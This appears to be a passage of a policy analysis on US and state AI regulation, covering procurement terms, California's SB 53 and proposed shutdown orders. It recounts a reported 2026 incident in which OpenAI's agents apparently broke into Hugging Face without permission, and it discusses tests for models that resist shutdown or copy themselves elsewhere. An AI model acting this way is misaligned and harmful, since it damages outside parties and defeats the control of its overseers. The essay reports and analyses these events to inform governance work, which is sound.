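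By November 20, Michael was telling CNBC that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". The Pentagon's dependence on Claude seems to have lasted months rather than years, because rivals sold models it could use instead. The Pentagon would have been in a weaker position if every supplier had insisted on the same two restrictions, or if only one company had a suitable model. An agency that wants to demand stronger safety testing has the same problem, since three or four frontier developers could all refuse.

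The department also needed technical knowledge to understand its own complaint. In a four-page memorandum that supplied the government's whole rationale, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. According to undisputed evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't alter a model, shut it down or see what users type once the department has installed it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving it for use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

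The Washington majority's worry about how Anthropic might design its models is more plausible, because a company could train the next version to refuse certain tasks. But the buyer can't learn from a contract term whether that has happened. Someone has to test each new version and guess which tasks the supplier might have wanted to block.

In this case, the government also had information that the developer lacked. Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on the department or directly see how the department used Claude. If officers had used it for mass surveillance of Americans, the company would have found out only through a leak or a news report. A restriction on use is easy to write into a contract, whichever side wants it, but only the customer has the records that show whether anyone broke it.

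### Companies and products that a contract doesn't reach

Contract terms bind only companies that choose to sell to the government, so they don't apply to a developer that trains a dangerous model but sells the government nothing. Even a supplier's contract may not cover its unreleased models. OpenAI was using the main model in the Hugging Face break-in internally, so a term about products delivered to an agency wouldn't have applied to it. An agency could ask for promises about the whole company, including its internal tests, but a developer that earns the value of the contract in a day could easily refuse.

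A supplier can also make a separate version for the government. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which scores the risk of each prompt but can't intervene and doesn't show Anthropic the scores. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Separate versions can be sensible, because a public health agency has good reasons to ask about diseases and a member of the public might not. But they mean that a safety term in a government contract may not benefit anyone else.

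Supporters of procurement conditions reply that terms spread when a company finds it cheaper to keep one product for all its customers. Whether it does depends on the term. Suppose a government contract brings a developer $40 million a year in profit, and the government is considering three conditions:

| Condition | Cost of applying it to everyone | Cost of applying it only to the government's version | Likely result |
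|---|---|---|---|
| A fuller test report with every release | $5 million | $6 million, because the separate version needs its own tests | Every customer benefits |
| Fewer refusals on sensitive subjects | $50 million, mostly from lost customers | $10 million | Only the government's version changes |
| Outside inspectors throughout training | $60 million | $60 million, because both versions come from the same training run | The developer turns down the contract |

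The figures are invented, but they suggest which terms a company will extend to its other customers. Terms about documents or security should spread fairly easily, because a company gains little by keeping two sets of paperwork or guarding only some of its servers. Terms about permitted uses probably won't spread, because the company can give each customer a different policy, as Anthropic did. A company may be unable to limit the most demanding safety terms, like the inspectors in the last row, to the government's version. It would then accept them only if the contract were worth more than the cost of complying.

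### Whose aims do the terms serve?

Procurement is easy to use, which makes it attractive to governments that lack specialists, but also to governments with aims unrelated to safety. In 2026 the Defense Department tried and failed to use it to make a developer drop two restrictions, while the budget office used it to pursue ideological neutrality. *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026) describes a similar use outside AI, in which the Trump administration enforced its policies on diversity in employment through federal contracts, backed by the threat of false-claims suits. A different administration could use contracts to require outside testing of every model it buys.

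The terms can also change without a new law. M-25-22 replaced a memorandum that the Biden administration had issued six months earlier. The Pentagon changed its position on Anthropic's two restrictions under the same president. While the restrictions were in force, the department granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the $200 million agreement. A few months later it called the restrictions unacceptable.

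Congress could set some terms by statute. The Vanguard USA article mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. A statutory condition would be harder for the next defense secretary to drop, and it would apply equally to every large supplier, so a company couldn't lose business to a rival by accepting it. But Congress would have to pass it, and governments like contract terms partly because they don't require new legislation.

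## How fast can these rules change?

A federal agency can rewrite a contract term in weeks, but most duties on frontier developers are in statutes, which take longer to amend. How soon a statute needs amending depends partly on whether legislators wrote it as a rule or as a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzed the economics of that choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, legislators decide in advance what the law requires, as they did when they chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, a judge or official decides in each case.

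A good rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to do the research first, but less to apply. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and $1,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $50,000 per case, mostly in experts' fees. The rule saves $49,000 per case, so it recovers the extra $1.9 million after 39 cases. Rules therefore suit things that happen often and in much the same way, like speeding.

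On cost alone, a standard looks better than a rule, because there are few frontier developers and their technology keeps changing. If a regulator handled 15 cases a year, the rule in this example would take almost three years to pay for itself, so it would never do so if it went out of date after two.

A state without specialists may be unable to find, at any price, the expert judgment needed to apply a standard such as reasonable care. It can more easily borrow experts once to set a numerical limit, then leave its ordinary staff to apply it. The governments that know least about AI therefore tend to prefer numerical limits, which go out of date soonest. A standard lasts longer because its meaning can change with practice. If careful developers start searching their agents' logs every day, a court could find a company careless for not doing so, without any change to the law.

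*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. It argues that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. As regulators learned more, they would add specific rules, such as a set procedure for testing dangerous capabilities. Meanwhile, they would have to closely supervise how companies interpreted the principles and urgently build up their own expertise.

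A government without specialists will struggle to provide that supervision. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting each large developer write its own rules on a broad subject, which officials can then enforce. In November 2026, the governor's advisers proposed that the state write the standards itself. Schuett and colleagues recommend roughly the same order, but with close supervision in the first stage, which California lacked.

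### Who can amend what

The EU, California and New York give the power to change their rules to different bodies.

| Rule | Who can change it | How long a change takes | Technical judgment required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | The Commission, by a delegated act, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Three months for objections, or six if either body asks for more time, plus the time to draft the change and consult national experts | How much compute the most advanced models now use, and whether compute is still a good guide |
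| EU treatment of a single model | The Commission, by designating the model | No fixed period | Whether a model below the threshold matches the most advanced ones |
| California's definitions of who is covered | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Usually about a year from the recommendation | How models and costs have changed, and where to move the line |
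| New York's implementing rules | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | At least 60 days for public comment, plus drafting; an emergency rule can take effect at once but normally lasts only 90 days | Depends on the rule |

The European Commission can use a delegated act to change certain details of an EU law without going through the whole legislative process. When it designates a single model, the Commission can consider the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and how many businesses use the model. Designation is therefore a standard, applied case by case, which makes up for the weaknesses of a fixed rule.

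An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power, to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. There is a reasonable case for removing it, because a company planning an expensive training run wants to know which law will apply when the run ends. The Attorney General's lawyers would also have needed advice on how to change the definition. But legislators need the same advice, and they take longer to act on it.

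If the legislature passed a bill in 2027 based on the Department of Technology's first recommendations, and the governor signed it that autumn, it would normally take effect on January 1, 2028.

The department's review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who must comply. A more serious gap is that it doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which let the Hugging Face break-in go unreported. Similarly, the European Commission can adjust the compute threshold by delegated act, but changing the AI Act's definition of a serious incident would require new legislation. Legislators in both places seem to have expected computing power to change faster than the ways models fail. New York's office has more freedom because it may consider additional reporting requirements, but its rules can't contradict the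 act.

Some proposed laws would give an agency much more discretion. A congressional bill would define advanced AI by a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and have the secretary of a new federal department adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes a proposed California measure that would have a new commission decide each year which companies to regulate. Such bodies could act faster than a legislature, but they would need staff able to make those decisions.

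### California's response to the break-in

In the second half of 2026, California's leaders wanted to amend their law, and they had an obvious reason to after OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The table counts the days from that date.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | 1 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 10 | 21 | The state's emergency office tells a legislative hearing that SB 53 didn't require a report |
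| August 22 | 33 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September 18 | 60 | Governor Newsom orders a study of possible amendments |
| November 18 | 121 | Newsom releases the recommendations |
| November 23 | 126 | Newsom says his administration has drafted legislation and wants it passed within 30 days |
| December 1 | 134 | Newsom announces plans for another executive order |

OpenAI's request covered much of what had gone wrong. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, it wanted California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get round other organisations' security, and to maintain cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed SB 53. Diario TI is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's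 August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation but didn't mention SB 53 by name.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days to report on four possible changes:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories;
- having verifiers check the documents that developers must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
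- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent losses of control.

California will need roughly eight to fifteen months to put its new AI auditing laws into practice, even on a schedule meant to be fast. Governor Newsom set the deadlines in the same month he signed the laws. The responsible agency has until May 1, 2027, to publish its criteria for verifiers and until December 1, 2027, to complete the groundwork for regulating auditors. Newsom was also reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

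The agency's report revived several ideas that California legislators had included in earlier drafts of SB 53 and then cut in 2025: outside checks, wider incident reporting, and whistleblower protection for contractors, which the advisers wanted to extend to former employees. A lack of technical knowledge therefore explains only part of the delay.

Newsom wanted to finish the work before he left office in early January. He said that if the next administration took it over, it would come "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026). By December 1, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, 2026). Newsom's planned order would let agencies start preparing for those laws before the legislature passed them.

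He hoped for a special session, in which a new law could take effect immediately. Under the state constitution, immediate effect requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Otherwise, a law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. The new legislature was due to be sworn in on December 7, and Wolffe thought the decision whether to call a session would more likely fall to governor-elect Becerra. After more than four months, California had a report and several draft bills but had not changed its definition of a critical safety incident.

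### Four months and one doubling

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. California took 121 days, or about one doubling, to get from OpenAI's discovery to a set of recommendations. If a new law takes effect on January 1, 2028, the whole process will have taken 530 days, or a little over four doublings. At that rate, if AI systems could complete one-hour tasks at the start, they would be able to complete tasks of about 20 hours by the end.

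This is a useful warning about the pace of legislation but weak evidence about danger. A model that can do tasks 20 times as long won't necessarily do 20 times as much harm. The trend comes from performance on test tasks and may not continue. The 121 days describe one state's response to one event, and the count would be longer if it started in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents using the internet without permission.

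Some rules don't need to change when capabilities double. A 48-hour reporting deadline works equally well whether a model can do an hour's work or a week's. But a test of dangerous capabilities might become too easy after one doubling, and a compute threshold gradually stops identifying the models it was meant for. California's law mostly leaves capability tests to the companies, which can update them faster than the state can move its threshold but can also weaken them.

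Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, said on September 4 that AI would probably advance faster than "the current speed of government action" (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They asked the leading developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development and let third parties verify it, though they didn't consider this a replacement for legislation. The companies could amend such an agreement faster than legislators could amend a statute, but they could abandon it just as quickly.

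### Which proposals could ordinary officials operate?

California's advisers proposed some measures that a clerk could apply and others that would be difficult even for a team of specialists. The measures also differ in how soon they would need revising.

| Proposal | What an ordinary official could do | What would need a specialist | What could make it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 48 hours | Compare two dates | Working out when the company knew | Very little |
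| State safety standards | Check that a licensed verifier has approved the developer | Writing the standards and turning them into tests | New capabilities and training methods |
| Proof that a developer can shut down its models | Attend a drill and time it | Checking that no copy is still running | Models that run in more places or resist shutdown |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Sign the order | Judging whether the danger justifies it | Very little, because the test is a broad standard |
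| Disclosure of compute used to automate AI development | Read the figure | Deciding which work counts | Changes in how developers work |
| Limits on AI used to develop AI | Compare the figure with the limit | Choosing the limit | More efficient methods |

California's reporting deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The other two states allow 72 hours in ordinary cases, so a company that wanted a single schedule for all three would probably use California's. In the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI made its discovery on July 20, its report would have been due on July 22, a day after the public announcement. The wider definition of an incident would matter more than the deadline, though legislators would have to decide what to exclude, which is also the difficulty with near misses.

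The proposed state standards would take the most expertise to write. CalMatters reports that the state would refer to national and international standards, which would let it rely on outside specialists. If a statute required developers to follow the latest version of another body's standard, the requirement could change without a new vote in the California legislature. But the state would have less control over its own law, and it would still need someone to notice if the other body weakened the standard or let it go out of date.

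### A shutdown order

Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state couldn't use it simply because it disliked a model. The danger would have to be imminent, and the developer unable or unwilling to contain it (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). According to UA.News, the procedure would work like this:

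1. State officials find compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model.
2. They choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and order the developer to carry it out.
3. The order takes effect at once. The developer can ask a court to suspend it but must comply in the meantime.
4. The officials withdraw the order when the imminent danger has passed.
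5. The Office of Emergency Services investigates and updates its safety guidance.

Deciding whether to sign the order takes a great deal of technical knowledge. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so stopping all its models for a week would cost the company about $1.3 billion in revenue, and its customers would lose more. Suppose the shutdown would certainly prevent a $10 billion catastrophe. Counting only the lost revenue, the order is worth issuing if the chance of catastrophe is above 13%. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the threshold is 1.3%. An official might have a few hours to judge whether the chance is 5% or 20%, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

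A narrower order would do less harm if it were a mistake. Officials might stop one training run or disconnect one group of agents and leave the company's other products running. But they would need to know which agents to disconnect and whether that would be enough, so the duty to choose the least restrictive measure makes the decision more technical. A judge reviewing the order would face the same questions.

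The power to order a shutdown would probably not have helped during the July attack, because OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it ended. Shutdown orders are better suited to a company that knows what its model is doing and refuses to stop it.

The advisers also want developers to prepare for a shutdown. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes plans that developers would make with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. But models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the agency's report. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop its own copy but not copies that others have downloaded.

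The legislature could make some emergency decisions easier by using a more specific trigger. For example, it could require a developer to suspend any test in which an agent has entered an outside system without permission, and to restart only after an independent verifier approves. An official could apply this rule without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The rule would sometimes stop harmless work, but it might have stopped OpenAI's tests before July.

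### Limits on AI that develops AI

Developers already use AI to help build new models. The governor's office is most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The advisers would make companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would let the state cap that amount.

Disclosure is the easier part, but somebody has to decide what to count. If an engineer asks a model to find a bug in training software, that is arguably AI development. If a model runs 1,000 experiments and an engineer approves the best one, a company could say that a human was involved throughout. The unit matters too. If a developer keeps 10% of its computing on automated research while tripling its total computing, the share stays the same but the amount of automated research triples.

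A cap would also need a number. Specialists don't know how much automated research is safe, so they might set the cap too high to prevent anything or so low that it stops useful work, including safety research. As with training compute, better methods would let a company do more within the same limit. Officials could enforce the cap easily, but they would depend on specialists to keep revising it.

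State Senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would instead make major developers devote a set percentage of their research spending to safety, publish the figures and submit to independent verification (KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026)). Accountants could check most of this. The required amount would grow with a company's research budget, so legislators wouldn't have to keep raising it. But research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and sales, and a company would have a reason to count all of it as safety work.

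### Objections to mandatory standards

The libertarian Cato Institute argues for flexible, voluntary standards in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, its response to a federal outline that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October 2026. The paper praises the outline for relying on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which usually works with companies to write nonbinding guidance. NIST keeps revising that guidance, and many industries adopt it widely. Cato objects to prescriptive mandates and warns that a patchwork of state laws would harm companies.

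Cato has a good point about revision, since NIST can update its voluntary guidance without waiting for Congress. But a company can ignore that guidance when following it becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs the company to comply. If a state made the guidance compulsory, companies would have more reason to lobby over every revision, and NIST might revise it more slowly.

OpenAI's position is closer to California's. According to Diario TI, OpenAI supports SB 53 and wants states to adopt compatible laws that could later become a federal standard, an approach it calls reverse federalism. California's proposals would make this harder for a time, because New York and Illinois copied the version of the law that California now wants to change. To match the new version, each would need to pass another bill.

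Congress could set the rules for every state at once. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a standard, so Congress wouldn't need to rewrite it for each new generation of models. But federal officials would need specialists to decide which models to block. And if the law had a gap like the one in SB 53, no state could fill it before Congress did.

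Other members of Congress want the companies to wait for the government. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Standard reports that the House version would stop companies from training advanced systems or releasing new ones until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Developers can keep working while a legislature amends a law like SB 53, which leaves the public exposed to the risk in the meantime. Casar's bill would make developers wait instead, giving them a strong reason to want a competent regulator quickly. But opponents of the new department could prolong the pause by withholding the department's funding, and the pause would also stop harmless projects above the threshold.
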